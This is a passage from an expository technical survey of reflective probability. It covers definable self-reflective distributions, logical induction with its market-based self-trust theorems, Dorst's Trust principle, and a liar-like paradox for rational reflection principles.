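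The second argument relies on open intervals, because with closed ones P(φ) could be exactly a while **P**(⌜φ⌝) was infinitesimally below a. U needs less than set theory. According to *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, the basic facts about rational numbers are enough if coherence and reflection are written as schemas without quantifiers.

### What "limit-computable" means

A quantity is *limit-computable* if some ordinary program prints an endless series of guesses that converge to it. The program need not indicate when a guess is close. Anything one can calculate with a halting oracle is limit-computable. An ordinary program can replace the oracle by provisionally answering that each program it is asked about never stops, then changing the answer if it sees that program stop. If the calculation consults the oracle finitely many times, all of these answers are eventually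 correct.

To complete U, the program accepts each sentence until it finds a contradiction, then rejects that sentence and reconsiders every later one. We can write its current decisions on the first k sentences as a string of k binary digits, with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The leftmost digit that changes always changes from 1 to 0, so each revision makes the binary number smaller, and there can be at most 2ᵏ − 1 revisions. But the program cannot calculate when the last revision will happen. A contradiction might need a proof of a trillion lines, and until the program finds it, the guess for some P(φ) could be near 1 when the right value is near 0.

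This is a weak kind of approximation, but some ideals don't allow even that. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns from rewards in an unknown environment, is not limit-computable, so finite computation cannot approximate it. They also found a limit-computable version that is optimal to within any chosen margin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) gave a limit-computable construction of an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. For coherent distributions, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) observe in *Uniform Coherence* that convergence in the limit gives only weak guarantees about the guesses along the way.

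### Why no computable distribution will do

The use of a halting oracle is not a flaw in the construction. A program that approximated any coherent distribution over T, reflective or not, with error always below 1/2 would separate the theorems of T from the sentences that T refutes. Theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0, so the program could separate them by answering "yes" when its estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.

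No program can do this. For any candidate program, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence K that holds exactly when the program answers "no" to K. The program always stops, and T can verify any finite computation.

- If the program answers "yes" to K, T proves that it does, so T refutes K. The answer should have been "no".
- If the program answers "no" to K, T proves that it does, so T proves K. The answer should have been "yes".

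The argument also settles a question that Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen listed as open. They asked whether a reflective distribution could be computably approximable from below, meaning that a program prints lower bounds that rise to the true probability, and remarked that this might be easy to refute. It is impossible if the distribution is coherent. Subtracting lower bounds for the probability of not-φ from 1 gives upper bounds for the probability of φ. With bounds from both sides, one could wait until they were close together and so calculate P(φ) to any accuracy.

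There are intermediate levels between computable and limit-computable. Step 2 uses the oracle to produce a completion of U, and everything after that is ordinary computation. If another formula defines a completion, the same construction gives a reflective distribution computable from that completion.

### The price of hiding M from the theory

Step 1 works because T can prove very little about M. It cannot even prove that M(⌜0 = 1⌝) is below 0.9, because such a proof would refute a finite behaviour. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen regard this as a real drawback, and they call the method technical and not fundamental. The main reason to want a definable distribution in a reflective agent was to let the agent's theory reason concretely about it, but here the theory can prove hardly anything beyond what holds of coherent distributions in general.

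P is much more definite about M than T is, and it is wrong in some cases. Suppose T is strong enough to carry out the whole construction, including the use of Kakutani's theorem. Then T proves that if T is consistent, M is coherent over T and exactly reflective. The conclusion is a sentence of L about M that combines coherence with the inner principle. P must give this sentence at least as much probability as it gives "T is consistent". But *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that an exactly reflective distribution must give such a sentence probability 0, and the proof works for a formula as well as for a symbol. So P also gives "T is consistent" probability 0.

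| Statement (all of them true) | Does T prove it? | Probability under P |
|---|---|---|
| M(⌜0 = 1⌝) < 0.001 | No | 1 |
| 0.499 < M(⌜λ⌝) < 0.501 | No | 1 |
| If T is consistent, M is coherent over T and exactly reflective | Yes | 1 |
| T is consistent | No | 0 |
| M is coherent over T | No | 0 |

P therefore assigns probability 1 to the statement that step 1 succeeded and that M is just a finite list of values followed by zeros. The list's "finite" length is a non-standard number, which is why P's estimate of M's value for each ordinary sentence can still be accurate to within any margin. P thus assigns probability 1 to its own incoherence, whereas an exactly reflective distribution that used the free symbol **P** could at least assign probability 1 to its own coherence.

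A stronger theory, T plus the axiom that T is consistent, proves that M is coherent and exactly reflective. This doesn't help P, which is not a distribution over the stronger theory. Repeating the construction in the stronger theory would give a new formula M′ and a new distribution P′. P′ would assign probability 1 to the consistency of T and to these facts about M, but it would assign probability 0 to the consistency of its own theory, the same error that P makes about T.

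Another way to recover some knowledge is to include fewer behaviours in step 1. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen suggest this and leave open how far it can go. We can easily require M to output only numbers between 0 and 1, and limit step 1 to behaviours that such numbers can satisfy. T then proves that M has no other values, and the fixed-point argument still works because coherent distributions never have other values. Excluding more behaviours is harder, since T must remain consistent with M behaving like P for every coherent P that the argument considers.

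In a reply to *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Christiano wrote that it probably doesn't matter whether the theory proves useful facts about the distribution. He argued that as long as the distribution does not assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself, one can condition it on explicit observations of its own behaviour. He added that he might come to share the concern if he thought about it longer.

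For particular values, the reply seems right, and conditioning isn't even necessary, since P already gives probability 1 to every true statement that places a value of M strictly between two rationals. But the proviso about dogmatic falsehoods fails when T is strong, because P then gives probability 0 to the true statement that M is coherent, and conditioning on an observation can't raise a probability of 0. An agent that used P could predict any one of its own probabilities but would still reject the general claim that they are coherent. As a next step, Christiano suggested returning to his weaker double expectation property and replacing continuous functions with functions that can be approximated using a powerful oracle.

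### The conjecture about expectations

Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen conjectured that Fallenstein's reflection principle for expectations could be made definable in the same way. Exact reflection implies expectation reflection for sentences, so the distribution that M defines already satisfies the outer principle for them, meaning that the average value of M(⌜φ⌝) is P(φ). The valuable part of the conjecture is that a definable distribution could also give probability 1 to refl, the statement that its expectations about its expectations are correct.

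When Benson-Tilsen proved the expectation theorem later in 2015, he still thought a definable version should exist but found it less straightforward. His proof uses a series of theories, each making a general statement about the previous theory's proofs, so step 1 would have to guard against refutations from all of them at once. The proof also needs an expectation under which refl holds and **E** behaves like some reflective H. If a formula replaces **E**, the theory must not refute the conjunction of refl with any finite part of H's behaviour.

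Refute-then-obey has difficulty with the second requirement. A short list followed by zeros is enough to obey a finite behaviour, but obeying refl as well requires an entire function whose expectations about itself are correct, and the theory has to be able to verify that the formula produces one. Benson-Tilsen wrote that this step would take more work and might be false. Nobody seems to have published a proof or a refutation since, so the distribution that believes in its own reflectiveness still depends on a free symbol.

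## Approximating reflection with a computable process

No program can compute a coherent distribution over a theory that includes arithmetic. But a program can print a new list of probabilities every day, and the lists can converge to a coherent distribution. A single program of this kind can also satisfy approximate versions of exact, expectation and conditional reflection, which hold more and more closely as the days pass. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proves this for a method that treats probabilities as prices in a market.

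### Uniform coherence

Convergence alone guarantees little about any particular day. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) proposed an early stronger condition called uniform coherence. It places two requirements on the probabilities of sentences in sequences that a program can generate quickly. If each sentence implies the next, their probabilities have to converge. If exactly one of three sentences is true at each position, the three probabilities have to approach a total of 1. For example, each sentence of the form "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of length up to n" is provable, and under uniform coherence the probabilities of these sentences tend to 1 as n grows. Garrabrant did not know whether any program met the definition, and later marked the post as out of date.

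A uniformly coherent program need not give every true sentence a probability near 1, because the probability of φ(n) may tend to 1 while the probability of "φ(n) for all n" stays well below 1. A commenter on the post had first thought that such a program would believe all true sentences and therefore obey the reflection principle of the 2013 draft, but conceded the point. The same gap between single instances and general statements limits what a logical inductor can learn about itself.

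### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Suppose a share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Its price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of φ that day. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A *plausible world* on day n assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence proved so far true.

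A *trader* is a strategy that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The function must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the trade. The trader is *efficient* if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible values of its holdings, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, are bounded below but not above.

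For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50, the prover lists the sentence on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. In the worst plausible world, the trader is down $4.50 after day 9. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by $0.50 for each day of trading, and this profit grows without limit.

A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of price lists that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this condition has many consequences, including that the price of each sentence converges and that the limits P∞(φ) form a coherent distribution over the theory. The condition also implies inductive coherence, a related requirement on the price lists before the limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to statements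 nobody has yet proved or disproved.

### Finding the prices

Constructing a logical inductor requires prices that no efficient trader can exploit, even though the traders see those prices before they trade. Fixed points solve this problem too, but here a program can approximate them closely enough.

For a single trader on a single day, any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then cutting off the result at 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some price list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a share only if its price is $1 and sells one only if its price is $0, so its trades cannot make money in any world.

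If a trader buys one share of a liar sentence when its price is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise, the adjustment moves every price below 1/2 to 1 and every other price to 0. The adjustment therefore has no fixed point, for the same reason that single completions gave none in the proof of exact reflection. If the trader instead shifts continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there is some price at which it makes no trade, and the adjustment leaves that price unchanged.

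The trader trades only finitely many sentences on day n, so a program can search through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most $1/2ⁿ that day in any world. The gains over all days add up to less than $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues combine all efficient traders into one. The kth trader joins on day k, in copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy with budget b trades at a fraction 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of its normal size. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. But the daily search limits what the combined trader can gain, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

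### The self-knowledge theorems

The price program is an ordinary computation, so the language of arithmetic can describe it without a new symbol. Let **P**ₙ be that description, and let Eₙ and **E**ₙ be the corresponding expectations. The theorems below concern sequences that a program can generate efficiently, either of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … or of variables X₁, X₂, … with values between 0 and 1. The sign ≈ means that the difference tends to 0 as n grows. The letter m denotes a later day that a computable rule assigns to day n.

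| Theorem | What holds in the limit | Principle it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | If Pₙ(φₙ) is in an interval by a small margin, the price of the statement that it is tends to 1 | Exact reflection |
| Expectations of probabilities | Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[**P**ₙ(⌜φₙ⌝)] | Expectation reflection, for sentences |
| Iterated expectations | Eₙ[Xₙ] ≈ Eₙ[**E**ₙ(⌜Xₙ⌝)] | Expectation reflection, for variables |
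| Expected future expectations | Eₙ[Xₙ] ≈ Eₙ[**E**ₘ(⌜Xₙ⌝)] | The expectation principle for a later self |
| Self-trust | Given that the later price exceeds p, today's probability is at least p, with a softened condition | The interval form of conditional reflection |

The previous construction needed a formula M whose values the theory could not calculate. Here the theory can calculate every price on every day, but the proof becomes available only after that day's prices are fixed. Those prices need not be coherent, so today's liar sentence can have a price near 1/2 even though the theory will later prove or disprove it.

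### The trader behind expectation reflection

Garrabrant and colleagues derive the theorem on expectations of probabilities from a general result about provable relations between variables. The underlying idea is that a trader can make money whenever the market's estimates of its own prices are wrong.

In a logical inductor, the expectation of a variable X on day n is an average of n prices:

Eₙ[X] = (1/n) × (Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")).

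This is the cost of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each of these n statements. If X equals x, the statements with thresholds below x are true, so the bundle pays x, or up to 1/n more because of rounding.

Let X be today's price for φₙ. Suppose that on day 100 this price is 0.70, but its expected value is 0.60. The trader pays $0.60 for the bundle. Of the 100 statements, only the 70 with thresholds 0, 0.01, …, 0.69 are true, so the bundle is worth 70 × $0.01 = $0.70. Once the prover has run the price program for day 100 and listed the result, the bundle has this value in every plausible world, and the trader has gained $0.10.

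Suppose the expected value is too low by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. The trader buys one bundle on such a day, waits until the prover has settled its value, and then looks for the next opportunity. It never has more than one bundle at risk, but its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so this cannot happen. If the expected value is too high on infinitely many days, a trader can sell bundles instead. The same argument works for any positive error, so the error must tend to 0.

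The trader has to be continuous, so it buys a fraction of a bundle when the shortfall is between, say, 0.05 and 0.1, and nothing when it is smaller. Its strategy can refer to both the price of φₙ and the prices in the bundle, so it does not need to predict today's prices. It also needs no information about the meaning of φₙ.

### Why introspection needs a margin

The introspection theorem lets us choose the interval endpoints aₙ and bₙ and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

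- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < **P**ₙ(⌜φₙ⌝) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < **P**ₙ(⌜φₙ⌝) < bₙ") < εₙ.

For the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 and a margin of 0.01, the statement that today's price lies in the interval has a price near 1 if today's price is 0.7, and near 0 if it is 0.82. If today's price is 0.605, the theorem gives no guarantee for that day, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of the endpoint 0.6.

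Without the margin, the theorem would fail for the interval from 0 to 1/2, because it would leave no possible price on late days for χₙ, the liar sentence for day n:

χₙ ⇔ **P**ₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < 1/2.

The theorem includes a margin because traders are continuous. The trader behind the first half of the theorem buys shares in "aₙ < **P**ₙ(⌜φₙ⌝) < bₙ" according to a continuous threshold. It buys none if today's price is outside the interval, a full share if the price is inside by at least δₙ, and a proportional fraction in between. This trader never buys a false statement, so it can only profit if the statement is underpriced. But it buys almost nothing when the price is barely inside the interval, so it cannot correct the market there. The margins leave room for the liar sentence in a market, as open intervals do for an exactly reflective distribution.

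### The liar from day to day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, the price on day n of the liar with threshold p tends to p. The price of χₙ therefore tends to 1/2.

Suppose the price of χₙ is below 0.49 on infinitely many days. On those days χₙ is true, so a trader can buy it for less than $0.49, wait for the prover to confirm it, and collect $1. If the price is instead above 0.51 on infinitely many days, χₙ is false on those days, so a trader can sell it for more than $0.51 and never have to pay out. Both traders can make their trades continuous in the price by trading less as it approaches 1/2. Since neither can exploit the market, the price eventually stays between 0.49 and 0.51, and the same argument works for any narrower range around 1/2.

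The range can shrink with n. The proof uses a threshold of width 1/n, but any efficiently computable width works, including 1/2ⁿ. So from some day on, the price of χₙ is within 1/2ⁿ of 1/2. The liar's deviation is an ordinary number that eventually falls below every margin a program can efficiently compute, whereas in an exactly reflective distribution it is smaller than every positive fraction.

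The prices of related statements follow from this:

| Statement about day n | Its price on day n, for large n | Its price once the prover has settled it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 < **P**ₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < 0.501 | Near 1 | Tends to 1 |
| **P**ₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < 0.499 | Near 0 | Tends to 0 |
| **P**ₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < 1/2 | Near 1/2 | Tends to 1 or 0 |

The third statement is equivalent to χₙ, so its price on day n cannot stay near 0 or 1. The price of χₙ on day n is a definite fraction, and someone who calculates it precisely enough can tell which side of 1/2 it is on, but an efficient trader cannot predict this well enough to profit.

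Each χₙ is therefore true or false, and the proportion of true ones among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who makes a claim about you: at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability of less than 80%. The friend asks how likely the claim is to be true. As 10 a.m. approaches, your confidence must get so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as below 80%.

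The handstand sentence now holds exactly when its own price on day n is at least 1/2. By the same reasoning, its price on late days must be near 0, 1/2 or 1. As with exact reflection, the condition does not determine which.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) handles a similar liar with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves use the device. One program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle has to answer at random, and the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle can meet the threshold exactly, whereas the market only approaches it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* gives a limit-computable version of such oracles, but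 a logical inductor's prices for any given day are computable.

### Trusting later prices

If a logical inductor's price for φₙ is 0.3 today, its expected value for the price tomorrow, or on a much later day, is also close to 0.3, at least for large n. If the inductor can predict that a later price for φₙ will be pₙ, its price today is already near pₙ.

The proof first uses the theorem on iterated expectations to show that on the later day m, the expectation of Xₙ nearly equals the expected value of that expectation. Both are prices of things a trader can already buy or sell on day n. If their prices on day n differed persistently, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, then close the position on day m, when the prices nearly agree.

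Conditional reflection must be stated more carefully, because liar sentences rule out the version with a sharp condition. Let φₙ be a liar sentence about day m, true exactly when **P**ₘ(⌜φₙ⌝) < 1/2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the condition "the later price is above p" with a weight w. This is 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and proportional in between. Self-trust then requires

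Eₙ[φₙ × w] ≥ p × Eₙ[w], up to an error that tends to 0,

where φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For the liar about day m, the later price is much closer to 1/2 than δ, and the numbers come out as follows:

| Condition on the later price | Expected weight | Expected weight where φₙ is true | Required minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp: at least 1/2 | About 0.5 | 0 | About 0.25 |
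| Soft: above 1/2, with full weight from 1/2 + δ | About 0 | 0 | About 0 |
| Soft: above 1/2 − δ, with full weight from 1/2 | About 1 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 − δ |

Reflection fails only under the sharp condition. The inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 1/2 conditional on φₙ's later price being very close to 1/2, but about 0 conditional on that price being exactly 1/2.

A more general theorem allows any weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can define as a continuous function of the prices up to day m:

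Eₙ[Xₙ × w] ≈ Eₙ[**E**ₘ(⌜Xₙ⌝) × w].

If the weight w picks out the cases where the later price of φₙ is close to r, this gives an approximate version of the point form, P(A ∣ **Q**(A) = r) = r. The weight can also depend on the later prices of several sentences, so the theorem approximates both Miller's principle for a single event and Gaifman's axiom (VI), which conditions on several of the expert's probabilities.

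We get a conditional probability from either formula by dividing by the expected weight, Eₙ[w]. If Eₙ[w] tends to 0, the error, which also tends to 0, may be as large as Eₙ[w], and the theorem then does not constrain the conditional probability.

The later prices come from the same unexploitable market, so the cases of drugs and forgetting do not arise in the long run. They can still arise on particular days, because a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0.

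### One day at a time

A logical inductor also comes to assign high probability to satisfying expectation reflection. Let Rₙ be the statement that the expected value of **E**ₙ(⌜Xₙ⌝) on day n is within 0.01 of Eₙ[Xₙ]. From some day on, every Rₙ is true and the theory can prove it by calculating the prices. For any efficiently generated sequence of theorems, an inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the proof takes far longer than n days to find. So the price of Rₙ on day n tends to 1.

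By contrast, the general statement that Rₙ holds on every day from some day N on has probability below 1 in the limit unless the theory proves it, however many instances have been confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limit P∞ gives probability 1 only to theorems and probability 0 only to sentences the theory refutes.

The same result shows that P∞ is not exactly reflective about itself. If it were, with P∞ referred to by the formula that defines it as the limit of the prices, then every true statement that places a value of P∞ strictly between two fractions would have probability 1 and so be a theorem. A program could then calculate P∞ to any accuracy by searching for proofs of such statements, which is impossible for a coherent distribution. So the prices on each day satisfy reflection approximately, but the distribution they converge to does not satisfy it exactly.

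P∞ avoids a serious error of the definable distribution, which gave probability 0 to the consistency of its own theory when that theory was strong enough. If the theory is consistent, P∞ gives its consistency a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "there is no contradiction with a proof of up to f(n) symbols" tends to 1 as n increases.

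### Convergence and running time

Each of these guarantees holds only from some unknown day onward. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any logical inductor over a theory that includes arithmetic, no program can calculate when the price of each theorem will stay within a given distance of 1. Such a program could also decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem, by searching at the same time for a proof of φ and for a day when the price of φ is lower than the calculated bound allows for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of a non-theorem converges to something below 1.

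The theorems also guarantee nothing about a single sentence on a single day. For a fixed sentence φ, they apply to the sequence φ, φ, φ, … and guarantee only that the inductor eventually assigns accurate probabilities to statements about its current probability for φ. If no efficient program can generate a sequence of sentences, the inductor may misjudge its own probabilities for them indefinitely. A larger class of traders would extend the guarantees to more sequences, but the market would take longer to compute.

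The construction is far too slow to use. Each day the program tries one price list after another, and for each list it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences the traders mention. With 100 sentences there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give an overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the candidate prices. They suggest testing a small version in a limited domain, with simple traders and approximate methods for finding stable prices. They leave open whether it would learn logical patterns well in practice.

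## Whether meeting the principle justifies relying on one's own probabilities

A distribution can satisfy a reflection principle and still be a terrible guide to action. Take two worlds with prior weight 1/2 each and the following kernel, a more extreme version of Samet's expert who favours the wrong world:

| Actual world | Row's probability for world 1 | Row's probability for world 2 |
|---|---|---|
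| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The average probability for world 1 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches the prior, so expectation reflection holds. But the row always gives the false world the higher probability. Someone who bets $1 at even odds on the world with the higher probability loses $1 every time. Staying at 0.5 would be more accurate, with a squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.64. Swapping the two rows would always give the true world the higher probability without changing the average, so both arrangements pass the expectation test.

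Belief in one's own reflectiveness would exclude this kernel. The row for world 1 gives that world a probability of only 0.2, but the expected value of that probability under the same row is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. A distribution that is also certain of refl, like the one in the 2015 theorem, gives zero probability to worlds with such rows.

### Doubt about what one should think

The kernel also fails conditional reflection, because world 1 has probability 0 given that the row assigns it 0.8. But Dorst (2016) argues in *Evidence* that conditional reflection is too strong. Dorst reads **Q**(A) as the probability of A supported by a body of evidence, possibly the agent's current evidence, and requires the principle to hold in every world. By Samet's theorem, the agent must then be certain that she knows what her evidence supports. Dorst calls this a triviality result, because the principle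 was meant to describe how someone should respond to uncertainty about what her evidence supports.

In Dorst's example, three engineers, Lois, Mil and Hiedi, share complicated evidence about whether a plane is safe. They know that at least one of them will judge the evidence correctly. Lois is sure that the controls do not handle smoothly and gives safety a probability of 0.5. Hiedi is sure that they do and gives it 0.9. Mil can't decide and settles on 0.7. Even if the evidence supports 0.7, Mil can't rule out that the right answer is 0.5 or 0.9.

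Now Mil learns that 0.7 was right. Reflection requires her to stay there. But she had been inclined to think that the controls were not smooth, and went as high as 0.7 only because Hiedi is more of an expert than Lois. She has just learned that Hiedi got it wrong, so she should lower her probability, to 0.6 in Dorst's model. Learning what she should have thought gives her new information, which can change what she should think now.

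This diagnosis comes from Adam Elga, who proposed a principle called New Reflection in 2013:

P(A ∣ **Q** = q) = q(A ∣ **Q** = q).

The condition is that the expert's whole row is q. Before deferring to q, we update it on the information that it is the expert's row. For Mil, both sides are 0.6. If q already assigned probability 1 to being the expert's row, the right side is just q(A), and we return to the stronger form of conditional reflection that Spohn prefers.

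The misleading kernel passes this test. Only world 1 has the row (0.2, 0.8), so conditioning on that row gives world 1 probability 1, whether we start from the prior or from the row itself. The same happens with any kernel in which no two worlds share a row and each row gives its own world positive probability, so New Reflection barely constrains such kernels.

Dorst makes the point with an unmarked clock whose single hand is equally likely to be at any of twelve positions. After a glimpse, your evidence leaves open the true position and its two neighbours, with probability 1/3 each. If the hand is at 2, you should give "odd" a probability of 2/3, and if it is at 3, you should give it 1/3. So the evidence always favours the wrong answer about odd and even, and you know this before you look. The model satisfies New Reflection. It also satisfies the expectation principle, because your evidence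 gives each position a probability of 1/3 in three of the twelve equally likely cases.

### Trust and the value of free information

Dorst's replacement is called *Trust*. Its simple form is

P(A ∣ **Q**(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Given that the expert's probability for A is at least t, one's own should be at least t. The full principle requires the same thing after learning any further fact C:

P(A ∣ C and **Q**(A ∣ C) ≥ t) ≥ t.

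Applying the simple form to not-A shows that, given that the expert's probability for A is at most t, one's own should also be at most t. The misleading kernel fails at t = 0.8, where world 1 should have probability at least 0.8 but has probability 0. The clock fails in the same way for "odd" at t = 2/3.

The lower and upper bounds don't combine to give Reflection. If Mil learns that the evidence supports at most 0.7, she rules out Hiedi's answer and her probability drops to about 0.57. If she then learns that the evidence also supports at least 0.7, her probability rises to 0.6. The simple lower bound applies to her original probabilities given the second fact alone, not to the probabilities she has after learning something else about the evidence.

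Trust tolerates errors that Reflection forbids. The earlier rain forecaster gave rain 0.8 whenever it rained and 0.4 whenever it stayed dry, which is not confident enough in either case but leans the right way. The table compares this forecaster with the misleading kernel and with the four-world model built from Gaifman's recipe:

| Kernel and prior | Expectation | Conditional | New Reflection | Trust | Even-money bets on the favoured side |
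|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading kernel, (1/2, 1/2) | yes | no | yes | no | always lose |
| Rain forecaster, (2/3, 1/3) | yes | no | yes | yes | always win |
| Rain forecaster, (1/2, 1/2) | no | no | yes | yes | always win |
| Four worlds in two cells | yes | yes | yes | yes | win 75% of the time on A |

So expectation reflection is neither sufficient nor necessary for probabilities to be worth relying on. The misleading kernel satisfies it, yet bets based on that kernel always lose. The forecaster with the even prior wins every bet without satisfying it.

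The reason Trust tracks usefulness is that a threshold is what matters for a decision. Suppose you can have c dollars in cash or a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and you let the expert choose. The expert takes the ticket when **Q**(A) is at least c. Compared with always taking the cash, your expected gain is

P(**Q**(A) ≥ c) × [P(A ∣ **Q**(A) ≥ c) − c].

This is never negative if and only if the simple form of Trust holds at c. The same argument gives the full principle if the tickets are cancelled unless C is true.

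I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value, meaning that you should expect to do at least as well by looking before you choose as by choosing now. Dorst points out that Good's proof assumes the evidence divides the worlds into cells, so that you can always tell which cell you are in. The clock example does not meet this assumption, and looking first in that case makes you lose bets on odd and even.

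Dorst proves that, in a particular class of models, Trust holds if and only if information has value, meaning that for every decision problem you expect to do at least as well by following the evidence as by any fixed choice. Each model starts with one probability distribution over the worlds and assigns to each world the set of worlds that the evidence there leaves open. That world's row is the starting distribution conditioned on this set. Roughly, Trust then requires that when two of these sets overlap, one contains the other. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues generalise the proposal in *Deference Done Better* (2021). They define deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of one's own, and they find that the conditions for this lie between Reflection and New Reflection.

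The overlapping sets in the clock case don't form a tree, so Dorst has to redescribe the case to keep Trust. In his version, you settle on a best guess and then perhaps on a margin of error, and the position of the hand no longer fixes your evidence by itself. If your evidence is what you know, Trust also implies that whenever you know something, you are in a position to know that you know it. Dorst counts this as an argument for that thesis, but someone who already rejects the thesis could equally count it against Trust.

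The self-trust theorem for logical inductors has the form of simple Trust with a softened threshold. It therefore supports letting one's later prices determine one's decisions, up to an error that shrinks over time. Expectation reflection alone does not support relying on later prices to this extent.

### Does exact reflection ask too much?

Exact reflection requires a distribution to be certain, to within any margin, of what its own probabilities are. The distribution could still be unsure whether better reasoning from the same evidence would give different ones. Exact reflection would seem to be a mistake if it were reasonable to be unsure of one's own probabilities, but the case of the engineers does not show that this is reasonable, because Mil knows that her probability is 0.7 and is unsure only whether it should be. The objection has force only against someone who reads **P** as "the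 probability that the evidence supports".

A limited reasoner can arguably be somewhat uncertain even about the actual values of its probabilities, because working them out takes time. The theorems on logical induction include margins that allow for this. It is disputed whether such uncertainty excuses a wrong average. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) survey the Dutch book arguments for the expectation principle about future probabilities. Critics say these arguments assume that the agent is certain what her own probabilities are. Zollman and Dorst find that the disagreement depends on whether agents who lack this certainty are known to act reliably on their probabilities.

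Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.7 but expects her own probability for A to be 0.5. She will sell, for $0.51, a contract that pays whatever price she puts on a ticket worth $1 if A is true. If she reliably acts on her probabilities, that price is $0.70, and she loses $0.19 whatever happens. The loss isn't guaranteed if her behaviour might not match her probabilities. A market's behaviour always matches, because its prices are its probabilities, and the trader that enforces expectation reflection in a logical inductor profits in much the same way.

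Exact reflection does not require a distribution to have any connection with the outside world. In a finite model, any distribution is exactly reflective if every world has that distribution as its row, even if it gives 0.99 to the claim that you can fly by flapping your arms. Such a distribution would also pass Trust, since learning its own probabilities would not change them, and its advice would be evaluated using the same bad probabilities. Trust has the same limitation whenever the prior is as bad as the expert. An exactly reflective distribution is reliable about its own probabilities, but whether to bet on its other opinions depends on where they came from.

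### A paradox for very weak principles

Neither Trust nor New Reflection was designed for a language with liar sentences. The liar argument against the interval form of conditional reflection also applies to simple Trust, so no distribution satisfies simple Trust for every sentence.

One might hope to save something weaker. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, considers a principle that most people would accept without thinking:

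Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

Here Cr is the ideally rational probability. The principle requires zero credence in "A is true, and the rational probability of A is zero". It follows from simple Trust, and from New Reflection if there are only countably many candidates for the rational probability function. Elga's objection doesn't apply to it, because conditioning on new information can change a probability of 0.7 but can't raise a probability of 0.

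Now let L be a sentence that is provably equivalent to Cr(L) = 0:

1. By the principle, "L and Cr(L) = 0" has probability 0.
2. The second half is equivalent to L, so "L and L" has probability 0, and therefore so does L.
3. But "L has probability 0" is what L amounts to. We have proved L.
4. Something we have proved should not have probability 0, which contradicts step 2.

The argument doesn't use proof by contradiction, the law of excluded middle or reasoning by cases, the steps usually blamed for the liar paradox. Schechter considers several replies, all of which have drawbacks. Giving up the principle seems to mean giving up on rational reflection altogether. One can say that L has no rational probability, or set up a hierarchy of probability symbols as Tarski did for truth. One can also accept the contradiction and change the logic, but a companion paradox modelled on Curry's leads to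 probability 1 for any claim, and accepting that result is hopeless.

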